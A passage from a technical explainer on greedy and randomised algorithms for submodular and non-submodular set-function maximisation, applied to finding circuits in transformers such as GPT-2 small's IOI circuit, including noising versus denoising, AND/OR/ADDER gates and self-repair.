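A researcher who has no particular limit on the number of components in mind can instead subtract a penalty λ for each one and maximise f(S) − λ|S|, where |S| is the number of components in S. This lowers every marginal gain by λ. If f is submodular, the penalised score is too, because subtracting the same constant from every gain preserves diminishing returns. But the penalised score is not monotone, since adding a component that raises f by less than λ lowers it.

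If each head in the earlier six-prompt example carries a penalty of 1.5 prompts, Z scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and X and Y score 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 each. Greedy picks Z first. Adding X or Y would then cover one more prompt but add another penalty of 1.5, so greedy stops at 2.5. X and Y together score 6 − 3 = 3.

### Random greedy

*Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple remedy for non-negative submodular scores under a size limit of k. Its algorithm, random greedy, repeats the following steps k times.

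1. Compute the marginal gain of every remaining component.
2. List the k components with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is negative. If this leaves fewer than k, fill the list with dummy components that do nothing.
3. Pick one entry from the list at random, each with probability 1/k, and add it to the set.

In the example with v and k = 10, the first list contains v and nine ordinary components, so the algorithm picks v with probability 1/10. If it picks an ordinary component, v's gain drops to 1, the same as the others'. v may then be on the second list, so the algorithm picks it in the second step with probability at most 1/10. From the third step on, v's gain is zero or less while more than ten ordinary components still add 1 each, so v is no longer on the list. The algorithm therefore avoids v with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in which case it scores 10. Its expected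 score is at least 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 2 = 8.48, compared with 2 for plain greedy.

The randomness repairs the first line of the proof. A given component enters the set with probability at most 1/k per step, so after i steps the set S_i contains it with probability at most 1 − (1 − 1/k)^i. For a non-negative submodular score, adding a random set to O can't do much damage on average if no single component is likely to be in that set. Precisely, if each component is in the random set with probability at most p, the expected value of the union is at least (1 − p) · f(O). The first line therefore becomes

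(1 − 1/k)^i · f(O) ≤ the expected value of f(S_i ∪ O).

The rest of the proof works much as before, except that the expected gain of each step is now the average of the k gains on the list. Following the inequality through k steps gives

expected f(S_k) ≥ (1 − 1/k)^(k−1) · f(O) ≥ (1/e) · f(O).

The guarantee is about 37% for large k and 38.7% for k = 10. Mualem and Feldman show that it improves steadily as the score gets closer to monotone, following the formula m(1 − 1/e) + (1 − m)/e, where m measures how close the score is to monotone.

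| Monotonicity ratio m | Plain greedy | Random greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 50% |
| 0 | none | 37% |

Random greedy needs about as many evaluations as plain greedy, and its worst-case guarantee is never lower. But the guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may still pick v. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the best set makes it unlikely that the final set contains v. In the example, the probability that five independent runs all pick v is about 1 in 4,000.

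The algorithm in *If it is Good Then Drop it* (2026) is also designed to pass over some good components, and it reaches the same 1/e guarantee under more general limits, such as a maximum number of heads from each layer. At random times, it swaps one component of the current set, and it sometimes discards a component that is in both the current set and the best set it could swap towards. Discarding such components is necessary when the score is not monotone.

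### Double greedy

If there is no size limit, double greedy gives a better guarantee. It works forwards and backwards at the same time.

1. Start with two sets, A = ∅ and B = V, and go through the components in any order.
2. For each component e, compute a, the change in score from adding e to A, and b, the change in score from removing e from B.
3. If a ≥ b, add e to A. Otherwise remove e from B.

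Every component ends up in both sets or in neither, so A and B are the same at the end. The procedure takes 290 evaluations for 144 heads.

If the algorithm considers v before ten ordinary components, it compares adding v to A, which starts empty, with removing v from B, which starts with all eleven components. Adding v gains 2, while removing it raises the score from 2 to 10, a gain of 8, so the algorithm removes v. Adding each ordinary component to A then gains 1, while removing it from B would lose 1, so the algorithm keeps all ten and finds the best set.

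This deterministic version always achieves at least 1/3 of the best value if the score is non-negative and submodular. The randomised version keeps e with probability a/(a + b), counting negative values of a or b as zero, and achieves 1/2 on average. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Buchbinder and Feldman later found a more elaborate deterministic version that also guarantees 1/2.

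No algorithm that makes a reasonable number of evaluations can guarantee more than 1/2 of the best score. A two-component example used by Mualem and Feldman shows why. Let a set score 1 if it contains exactly one of the two components and 0 otherwise. Someone who can't tell the components apart must include each with the same probability y. If the choices are independent, the expected score is 2y(1 − y), which is at most 1/2, while the best set scores 1. The proof replaces each component with a large group of components that look identical and hides which group each belongs to. Almost every set an algorithm tests then contains about the same share of both groups, so its score doesn't help to identify which components belong to which group.

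For circuits, maximising a score without a size limit or a penalty for each component is usually pointless, because the full network already does well. Mualem and Feldman note that returning all the components achieves at least a fraction m of the best possible score. Double greedy becomes useful when each component carries a penalty, but a large penalty can make some sets' scores negative, and then the guarantee of 1/2 no longer applies.

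### The best guarantees known in 2026

Under a size limit, researchers have improved on random greedy's 1/e ratio in small steps. Chen and colleagues list ratios of 0.372, 0.385 and 0.401 for a class of constraints that includes size limits. Two preprints from October 2026 improve on these ratios. Aggarwal and Lu (2026), in *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, reach 4/9, or about 0.444, and Aggarwal and Du (2026), in *A (2√3−3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, reach about 0.464. Both guarantees fall short of the stated ratio by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small.

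Aggarwal and Lu also prove that no algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations can guarantee more than about 0.4704 under a size limit, improving on the previous bound of 0.478. Feldman and Kuhnle (2026), in *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint*, independently proved a bound of 8/17, or about 0.4706. If these results are right, the best possible guarantee lies between 0.464 and 0.4704. That is at least 16 percentage points below the 63% that can be guaranteed when scores are monotone.

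The upper end of this range looks more secure than the lower end because two separate constructions give almost the same limit. The 0.464 algorithm is very new, and its proof relies partly on a finite list of inequalities that Aggarwal and Du verified in exact arithmetic. Feldman and Kuhnle, writing in the same month, still give 0.401 as the best known ratio.

These algorithms are also much harder to use than random greedy. They assign each component a probability of being in the set, adjust the probabilities gradually and convert them into a set at the end. Estimating the score for each setting of the probabilities requires sampling many random sets, and for a circuit, each sample requires running the network on all the prompts again. Mualem and Feldman considered even the 0.385 algorithm too complicated to be very practical and described random greedy's 1/e as arguably the best ratio for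 a simple method.

### Why the score must not be negative

The original theorem did not need to require a non-negative score, because a monotone score with f(∅) = 0 is never negative. A non-monotone score can be negative, so random greedy's guarantee needs this requirement. The guarantee assumes that f(S_i ∪ O) is at least zero even when S_i contains something harmful. If f(S_i ∪ O) could be −1,000, a small probability of that value could outweigh all the other cases in the average.

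Scores for circuits can easily be negative. Researchers often normalise faithfulness as

(F(S) − F(∅)) / (F(V) − F(∅)),

so that the full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. A circuit that does worse than the fully ablated model then has a negative score. For example, if F(V) = 3.5, F(∅) = 0.5 and F(S) = −1, the circuit scores −0.5. The overshoot score can be negative too: a fourth head with an effect of 0.6 would bring it down to −0.4.

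Feldman and Kuhnle point out that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best score if scores can be negative. On some hard problems, the best set scores 1 and no efficient algorithm can reliably find a set that scores more than 0.48. Subtracting 0.5 from every set's score does not change the marginal gains, so the score is still submodular, and the best set now scores 0.5. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of that would have to return a set with a positive score. Such a set originally scored more than 0.5, so no efficient algorithm can reliably find one.

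The empty set scores −0.5 in this argument, but normalising its score to 0 does not help, as adding a penalty for each component shows. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can tell whether one of Feige's coverage problems has k heads that cover every prompt, or whether each new head covers only 1/k of the prompts still uncovered. Suppose the penalty for each head is 0.9/k of the total number of prompts. In the first case, the best set covers every prompt and scores 10% of the total after the penalty. In the second, the best set has about k/10 heads, which cover 10% of the prompts. Their penalty is about 9.5%, so the set scores roughly 0.5%. An efficient algorithm that always got much more than 5% of the best score could therefore tell the two cases apart. As the penalty per head approaches 1/k, this 5% falls towards zero.

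Negative scores have no easy fix. Adding a constant to make every score non-negative preserves submodularity but makes the guarantee almost meaningless. If scores range from −3 to 1, adding 3 raises the best value to 4, of which random greedy guarantees about 1.47. Subtracting the 3 leaves −1.53, which is worse than the empty set. Replacing negative scores with zero can destroy submodularity. If three heads have additive effects of −1, +1 and +1, and the harmful head is already included, adding one positive head raises the total from −1 to 0, so the replaced score stays at 0. Adding the other then raises it to 1. The second head therefore gains more than it would have without the first, which submodularity rules out.

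### Distorted greedy

A weaker kind of guarantee is possible if the negative part of the score is only a price. Let the score be g(S) − c(S), where g is monotone and submodular with g(∅) = 0, and c(S) is the sum of fixed, non-negative prices of the components in S. Distorted greedy, an algorithm from 2019, gives g little weight at first and increases the weight as it goes along. At step i, counting from 1 to k, it finds the component e with the largest value of

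(1 − 1/k)^(k−i) · [g(S ∪ {e}) − g(S)] − c(e)

and adds it if this value is positive. The resulting set S satisfies

g(S) − c(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · g(O) − c(O),

where O is the set of at most k components with the best score after costs.

The low initial weight helps distorted greedy avoid components that do a lot at once but carry a large penalty. Suppose an MLP layer covers 100 prompts with a penalty of 88, while ten heads each cover a separate ten of these prompts with a penalty of 1. After subtracting penalties, the MLP layer is worth 12 and each head is worth 9. Plain greedy takes the MLP layer, after which the heads add no coverage, and it ends with 12. With k = 10, distorted greedy starts by multiplying coverage by 0.9^9, or about 0.39. The MLP layer is then worth 39 − 88 = −49, and each head is worth about 2.9. Distorted greedy takes the ten heads one by one and ends with 100 − 10 = 90.

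If every component has the same penalty, distorted greedy has no advantage over plain greedy. Weighting the gains and subtracting the same penalty from each doesn't change which component ranks first, so both methods add components in the same order and can differ only in where they stop. Plain greedy stops when the next gain is smaller than the penalty or when it has k components. Because gains shrink, no other stopping point within the k-component limit scores higher. Plain greedy therefore does at least as well as distorted greedy, and distorted greedy's guarantee applies to it too.

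The guarantee subtracts the penalty as a separate term, so it does not promise any fixed share of the best score. *Guarantees of Stochastic Greedy Algorithms for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraint* (2019) makes the same point about a related method for scores with a penalty. When the penalty is large relative to the benefit, the guarantee may be useless. For example, if the best set has a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 7, its score is 3, but the formula guarantees only 6.3 − 7 = −0.7, which is less than the empty set's score of 0.

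## What goes wrong when components work only together, or stand in for one another?

Forward greedy selection can miss components that have an effect only in combination. Suppose components a and b are worth 1 together and 0 apart, while c and d are worth 0.1 each, whatever else is in the set. This score is monotone, because adding a component never lowers it. It is not submodular, because b adds 0 to the empty set but 1 to a set that contains a.

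With a budget of two, greedy selects c and d and scores 0.2, while the best set, {a, b}, scores 1. If c and d added only 0.001 each, greedy would reach 0.2% of the best score, and with even smaller values this share can be arbitrarily close to zero. A larger budget does not help much if the network has many components like c and d, because a and b each add nothing without the other, so greedy selects every component with a small effect first.

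The proof of the 63% guarantee fails at its third line, where the joint gain of the best set is assumed to be at most the sum of its members' individual gains. Here a and b each have an individual gain of 0, but their joint gain is 1. The other three lines still hold, but they no longer bound how much value greedy has left behind. The submodularity ratio γ, which measures how far a score is from being submodular, is 0 for this pair.

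Testing pairs as well as single components would find a and b, but it would miss three components that have an effect only when all three are present.

### Why no efficient method can guarantee a good set

Suppose a researcher wants the best ten of 144 heads. Every set of ten or fewer heads scores 0, except for one secret set of ten, which scores 0.5. Larger sets score 1 for each head beyond ten. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) uses a function of this form, which is monotone and supermodular. As in the submodular case, the scores of other sets give no clue to which heads are in the secret set. A search that tests a million different sets of ten has about a 1 in 770 million chance of finding it, and any other ten heads score 0.

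Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, state that no algorithm for maximising monotone scores can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best value without exponentially many evaluations, even if the score is known to be supermodular. Monotone scores are a very broad class. *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (2014) lists several classic problems that can be expressed as maximising such a score under a constraint, including finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected.

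Chen and Waggoner study which information to acquire before making a decision. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once she has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and she needs both numbers to know whether they are. Chen and Waggoner show that even statistically independent pieces of information can interact in any way. For every monotone score, they construct a decision problem in which the pieces of information are independent coin flips and the value of each set of flips equals that set's score.

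The limit is less severe if the complements are weak. *Greed is Still Good* considers scores that are the sum of a monotone submodular part and a monotone supermodular part. Each component has a ratio, which is what it adds to the supermodular part on its own divided by what it adds when all the others are present. The supermodular curvature κ is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a share of 1 − κ for all scores with curvature κ. If the smallest ratio is 0.4, the limit is 40%. In the example with a and b, the smallest ratio is 0, so κ = 1 and the limit is zero.

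### Why a transformer should contain complements

A later head's behaviour depends on what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. In the IOI circuit, a name mover that lacks the S-inhibition heads' signal has little information about which of the two names to copy. Without a name mover, the signal reaches the end of the sentence but no head converts it into an answer. In an idealised version of the circuit, either kind of head alone therefore adds nothing to the sufficiency score.

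Forward greedy handles this badly because it starts with every head ablated. A later head added alone has no useful input, and an earlier head added alone has no later head to use its output. The longest route in the IOI circuit runs from previous-token heads through induction heads and S-inhibition heads to name movers. If this were the only route, with one head at each stage, any set of fewer than four heads would score zero, so all four heads would have zero gain at greedy's first step.

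Components in the same layer can also be complements. A neuron may respond only when the combined output of several heads raises its input past a threshold that no single head's output can reach. Attention also multiplies two quantities, one computed at the attending position and the other at the position it attends to, so a head may need the right information at both.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* used mean ablation to compute synergy minus redundancy for all 45 pairs of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small. The highest value, +0.193, was for an induction head (5.5) and an S-inhibition head (7.3), two layers apart. Heads with the same role, such as the name movers, were mostly redundant with one another. These results agree with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads, but results from ten heads chosen from a known circuit are weak evidence about the model's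 other 134.

### Sufficiency and damage are mirror images

Complements defeat greedy selection on the sufficiency score but not on the damage score. To see why, let f be the sufficiency score, so that the damage score of a set T is

g(T) = f(V) − f(V∖T).

The marginal gain of a component e on the damage score is then

g(T ∪ {e}) − g(T) = f(V∖T) − f(V∖(T ∪ {e})).

The right side is what e adds to the sufficiency score when it joins all the components that are neither e nor in T. That set shrinks as T grows. If f is submodular, e adds at least as much to the smaller set, so the amount it adds to the damage score never falls as T grows, and g is supermodular. The same argument run backward shows that if g is supermodular, f is submodular. Reversing the inequalities shows that f is supermodular exactly when g is submodular.

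Mathematicians call g the dual of f. *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra* (2022) states the relation for general set functions, and *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) states it for games in which groups of players earn a joint reward.

For a single pair of components j and k, the sign of one number is enough to tell the cases apart:

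f(A ∪ {j, k}) − f(A ∪ {j}) − f(A ∪ {k}) + f(A).

As *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) explains, a function is submodular exactly when this interaction is zero or less for every pair and every set A that contains neither component. If a pair controls a behaviour worth 1 and A is empty, the interactions are as follows.

| Pair | Interaction on the sufficiency score | Interaction on the damage score |
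|---|---|---|
| Complements (AND) | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Substitutes (OR) | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

Greedy's guarantee therefore covers sufficiency when a network's components are all substitutes or independent, and damage when they are all complements or independent. But a researcher cannot simply switch to whichever score is submodular, because the two scores measure different things. Keeping one of two components preserves an OR behaviour, but destroying it requires removing both. An AND behaviour needs both components, so removing either one destroys it.

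### Which procedure finds which pair

Suppose forward greedy stops when adding any remaining component would not appreciably raise the score, and backward elimination removes any component whose removal does not appreciably change it. On the damage score, the selected components are the ablated ones, so backward elimination starts with everything ablated and restores a component whenever doing so does not bring the behaviour back.

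| Procedure | AND pair | OR pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forward greedy on sufficiency | Neither | One |
| Backward elimination on sufficiency | Both | One |
| Forward greedy on damage | One | Neither |
| Backward elimination on damage | One | Both |

Forward greedy selection by damage starts with the intact network. If two heads are substitutes, ablating either one alone does no damage, so greedy selects neither. If they are complements, ablating one destroys the behaviour, and then ablating the other adds no damage.

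Finding only one member of an OR pair is correct when the aim is the smallest sufficient set, but it misleads readers who take the circuit as a list of everything in the model that can produce the behaviour.

Backward elimination also solves the example at the start of this section. The full set scores 1.2. Removing c or d lowers the score by 0.1, while removing a or b lowers it by 1, so with a budget of two the procedure keeps a and b. It does less well when one component can stand in for a large group. Suppose the behaviour needs either component a or twenty other components working together. If the procedure tests a first, it removes a because the score doesn't drop, and it then has to keep all twenty of the others.

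### Restoring clean values is not the reverse of corrupting them

The duality assumes that both scores come from the same experiments. Ablation as defined earlier meets this assumption, because "ablate T" and "leave only V∖T intact" describe the same run of the network. But researchers often measure sufficiency by denoising and damage by noising, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress are not symmetric.

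Consider a chain in which head A copies a word and head B turns A's output into the answer.

| Experiment | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave these intact and ablate the rest: behaviour that remains | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paste clean values into a corrupted run: behaviour restored | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paste corrupted values into a clean run: behaviour lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both heads are necessary, so the first row has the AND pattern. The second row has the OR pattern. Restoring A alone is enough because B recomputes its output from the restored value. Restoring B alone is enough because its stored activation already reflects A's output, as the neuron's does in the "Nobel Peace" example. Denoising therefore makes two complements look like substitutes.

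In this example, the denoising and noising scores are both submodular, each with an interaction of −1. They are not duals of each other, because their interactions would then have opposite signs.

Denoising and noising do agree when the components work in parallel and the rest of the network depends on the prompt only through them. The AND and OR gates in Heimersheim and Nanda's paper have this form, with A and B both feeding a third component, C. In the AND gate, denoising A alone has no effect because B still has its corrupted value, whereas noising A alone breaks the behaviour. In the OR gate, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, and noising only one of them has no effect.

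### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the difference between the two directions to sort edges into three types. They consider a receiver, such as a head or an MLP, with edges from several senders.

- *AND gate:* the receiver affects the output only if every sender is active.
- *OR gate:* the receiver has its full effect as long as at least one sender is active.
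- *ADDER gate:* each sender contributes separately, so the receiver's effect shrinks with each one that the researcher ablates.

A toy transformer with two heads shows how a single layer can implement each gate. Each head writes 1, so the next layer receives x = 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many heads contribute. Let ReLU(y) be y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, and ReLU(x) is an ADDER gate. The AND function is convex in x, so the second head adds more than the first, while the OR function is concave, so the second head adds less.

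Chen and colleagues tested three ways of finding circuits. ACDC deletes edges one at a time. They call this "greedy search", but it is a form of backward elimination, so their results do not cover forward greedy. With noising, ACDC finds every edge of an AND gate and one edge of an OR gate. With denoising, it finds every edge of an OR gate and one edge of an AND gate, as in the table of procedures above. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect without first removing any others, so noising finds no OR edges and denoising finds no AND edges. Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent how strongly to keep each edge, has the same pattern as ACDC. All three methods find ADDER edges with either noising or denoising.

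To identify the gates, Chen and colleagues run a method once with noising and once with denoising, keeping about the same number of edges each time. Edges that only noising finds count as AND edges, edges that only denoising finds count as OR edges, and edges that both find count as ADDER edges. If one run kept many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges would appear in only one circuit and be mislabeled as AND or OR edges.

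Chen and colleagues also combine noising and denoising into a single search. Their combined version of ACDC measures how much an edge matters under each, and deletes the edge if the sum is below the threshold. Their version of edge attribution patching also adds the two estimates. For Edge Pruning, they learn the two sets of edge weights separately and average them, because training on both objectives at once can make the gradients interfere. The combined search takes at most about twice as long as the original.

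To check the gates on IOI in GPT-2 small, they ablated one or two edges into the same receiver and used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the output distribution.

| Gate | Effect with both edges | With one edge ablated | With both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

These numbers fit the definitions closely. However, the sorting already used interventions on individual edges, so the fit is partly built in.

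The gates also explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, that is, if the circuit as a whole has a high damage score. The smallest faithful circuit contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, whereas the smallest complete circuit contains all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit found by noising can therefore be faithful but omit edges that can substitute for the ones it includes.

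The following table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after they removed a circuit of 5,000 edges. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Edge attribution patching | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning | 21% | 11% | 11% |

The improvement is largest for edge attribution patching, which misses all OR edges under noising. Most of the gain comes from denoising, and combining it with noising adds little for the other two methods. The reason to combine them is that, at the same size, circuits from denoising alone were less faithful to the model's behaviour, while the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising. The evidence is weaker for small circuits. With 100 edges, the accuracy after removing ACDC's circuit fell from 73% to 63%, but each figure has a reported spread of about ten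 points.

Substitutes also make circuits less reproducible, because the edge a method keeps from an OR gate may depend on the search order or the random starting point. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. For ACDC, pairs of 1,000-edge IOI circuits differed on about 22 more edges on average with noising than with the combined search. For Edge Pruning, they differed on about 90 more.

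AND gates mostly joined senders with different known roles in the IOI circuit. Name movers, for example, needed both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR gates mostly joined senders with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate, the type of gate with the largest effects on the output.

We cannot tell from this study what share of a network's edges are complements, because the counts varied with the method. ACDC found roughly similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER edges in the same model. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the three types don't cover every possibility. In an XOR gate, for example, the receiver is active when exactly one of two senders is active. Changing either sender alone always changes the result, so both directions would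 find the edges and the sorting would label them ADDER.

Missing a substitute matters if the purpose is to remove a behaviour. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues searched for the circuit behind a model's harmful responses and ablated it. The model's accuracy at reproducing those responses fell from about 93% to 13% when they used the combined search, compared with 29% for edge attribution patching and 31% for Edge Pruning.

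### Self-repair

Some substitutes, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, become active only after an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. Self-repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study of the "Hydra effect" in which later components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and its backup does nothing while the name mover is working but can replace 70% of that contribution when it isn't.

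| Heads | Sufficiency score | Damage score |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 2 | 0.6 |
| Backup | 1.4 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The pair is submodular on the sufficiency score, with an interaction of −1.4, and supermodular on the damage score, with an interaction of +1.4. Ablating the heads one at a time reveals only 0.6 of the 2 points lost when both are ablated, and makes the backup look irrelevant. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that single ablations identified the eight backup name movers only slightly better than chance. Comparing heads before and after removing the three name movers identified the backups well.

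The effect also appears outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. It compared each head's direct contribution to the output with the change in the logits after that head was ablated, focusing on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though the logits still fell by a small but noticeable amount.

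Self-repair can also occur without substitutes. In IOI, the negative name movers contribute to it too, and McDougall and colleagues found that they work by a qualitatively different mechanism from the backup heads. In the earlier example, a head suppresses a quarter of the output of two name movers, so each name mover adds 1.5 whether or not the other is present. Ablating one lowers the total by 1.5 instead of 2, which looks like repair even though neither name mover replaces the other.

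### Complements and substitutes in the same circuit

A backup name mover still needs the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so the same circuit contains both kinds of interaction. In a simplified version, the behaviour is worth 1 and needs an S-inhibition head s together with either a name mover m or its backup b. On the sufficiency score, s and m have an interaction of +1 when b is absent, and m and b have an interaction of −1 when s is present. On the damage score the signs reverse, so one interaction is still positive. Neither score is therefore submodular, so the 63% guarantee does not apply to them.

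When the objective is sufficiency, forward greedy selects nothing because no single head has a positive gain. Backward elimination keeps s and one of the other two heads, and these two heads form a smallest sufficient set. When the objective is damage, forward greedy stops after selecting s, because ablating s already destroys the behaviour, so it misses both of the heads that write the answer.

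## What guarantee is left when the score is only roughly submodular?

Forward greedy still has a guarantee if the score is monotone and its complements are not too strong, but the guarantee weakens as the complements get stronger. Das and Kempe (2011) proved this in *Submodular meets Spectral* while trying to explain why greedy variable selection in statistics worked much better than existing theory predicted. Their guarantee depends on a single number, the submodularity ratio γ.

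### The submodularity ratio

Take a set L of components that are already in place and a set R of components outside it. The ratio for L and R is

(sum of f(L ∪ {e}) − f(L) over all e in R) / (f(L ∪ R) − f(L)).

The numerator is the sum of the gains in score from adding each member of R to L separately. The denominator is the gain from adding them all together. γ is the smallest such ratio over all relevant choices of L and R. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) states the usual convention that the ratio counts as 1 when both gains are zero. A set R with one member always has ratio 1, so γ is never above 1. A monotone score is submodular exactly when γ = 1 over all sets.

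For an AND pair worth 1 together and 0 apart, the ratio is (0 + 0)/1 = 0. If each component were worth 0.2 alone, the ratio would be 0.4. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured an AND gate in GPT-2 small whose two edges had effects of 0.02 and 0.04 separately and 0.50 together, which gives a ratio of 0.12.

### The changed line of the proof

Submodularity entered the proof of the 63% guarantee only at the third line, where the joint gain of the best set is at most the sum of its members' individual gains. By the definition of γ, the joint gain is at most 1/γ times that sum. The other three lines stay the same, so

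f(O) − f(S_i) ≤ (k/γ) · [f(S_(i+1)) − f(S_i)].

Each greedy step now closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the gap is left, which is never more than e^(−γ). Therefore

f(S_k) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · f(O).

| γ | Guaranteed share of the best value | Components needed for a 63% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | k |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 2k |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 5k |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 10k |
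| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column comes from running greedy for more than k steps while still comparing its result with the best set of size k. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016) point out in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* that γ may fall in a longer run, because the greedy set is larger and γ becomes a minimum over more sets. To use the row for γ = 0.2, a researcher would need to know that γ is still 0.2 for a greedy set of 5k components.

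γ also takes no account of how much the complements are worth. Suppose 142 heads contribute independently and the other two form an AND pair worth 0.001 logits. γ is 0, so there is no guarantee, although greedy can lose at most 0.001 logits. Das and Kempe suggest a way around this. If the best set would add no more than 20% to greedy's current value, greedy already has at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the best value. We can therefore leave out every R whose joint gain is below that level when computing γ.

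### Which sets the conditions must cover

The proof uses the ratio only when L is one of greedy's intermediate sets and R is the part of the best set that greedy hasn't picked yet. But the researcher doesn't know the best set, so she has to allow for any R of up to k components. L and R together can contain almost twice as many components as the budget allows, so for a budget of ten heads, the condition covers sets of up to 19.

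The same is true of monotonicity, which the theorem still requires. The first line of the proof compares O with S_i ∪ O, and that union can also be larger than the budget. In the earlier example, a set scores one point per component unless it contains v, in which case it scores 2. With a budget of three, the score is monotone and submodular on every set within the budget, because adding v to two ordinary components leaves it at 2. Greedy takes v first and ends with 2, while three ordinary components score 3. Greedy therefore gets 66.7% of the best value, less than the 70.4% that the original theorem guarantees for k = 3. The score first falls when v joins three ordinary components, so a researcher who tested only sets of up to three would miss the drop.

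Without monotonicity, γ can also be negative. If two heads each lower the score by 0.1 alone but raise it by 0.5 together, their ratio is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. Researchers have measured negative ratios for real attention heads.

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, apply the theorem to a language model without proving either condition. Their method selects a few attributes, such as "Concise" or "Formal", from a list of 42 and adds them to a prompt to suit a particular user. The score measures how much the attributes favour answers the user preferred over answers the user rejected. They assume that γ is positive. They acknowledge that an attribute can lower the score, but argue that greedy can skip any attribute with a negative gain, so greedy's own score never falls. This doesn't repair the first line of the proof, which requires that adding greedy's picks to the best set doesn't lower that set's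 score. In the example above, greedy wouldn't skip v, because v's gain is 2 when greedy picks it.

The comparison with exhaustive search is better evidence. On a real dataset with a budget of three attributes, greedy's score was close to the best possible. But there are only 11,480 sets of three attributes, so at that size we can check them all and don't need a theorem.

### Curvature

γ measures how much gains can rise when components join together. Curvature, written α, measures how much they can fall. It is the smallest number such that every component keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its gain, however many others join before it. If α = 0, no gain ever falls and the score is supermodular. If α = 1, some component can lose its entire gain.

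Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, combined the two numbers. For a monotone score, greedy gets at least

(1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ))

of the best value. When α = 1 this is Das and Kempe's guarantee, and as α approaches 0 it approaches γ.

| γ | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
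| 0.2 | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Low curvature improves the guarantee a lot when γ is near 1 but hardly at all when γ is small. Bian and colleagues also show that no analysis using only γ and α can give a better guarantee. For any values of γ and α, they construct a score where a component of the best set ties with a worse one at every step, so greedy may pick the worse one each time.

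Curvature is unlikely to help with circuits that contain backups. In the earlier self-repair example, the backup head loses its entire gain once the name mover is in place, so α = 1.

### When γ is provably positive

Das and Kempe studied linear regression, where the task is to choose k of n variables to predict another variable, Z. Their score is R², the share of Z's variance that the best linear combination of the chosen variables explains. They proved that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any 2k variables. This eigenvalue is 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and close to 0 if some linear combination of them is nearly zero.

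The case of two variables shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the variables have a positive correlation ρ with each other, and each has a correlation of size b with Z. The smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is then 1 − ρ, and each variable alone has an R² of b².

| Correlations with Z | R² of both together | Ratio | Ratio if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 2b²/(1 − ρ) | 1 − ρ | 0.1 |
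| Same sign | 2b²/(1 + ρ) | 1 + ρ | 1.9 |

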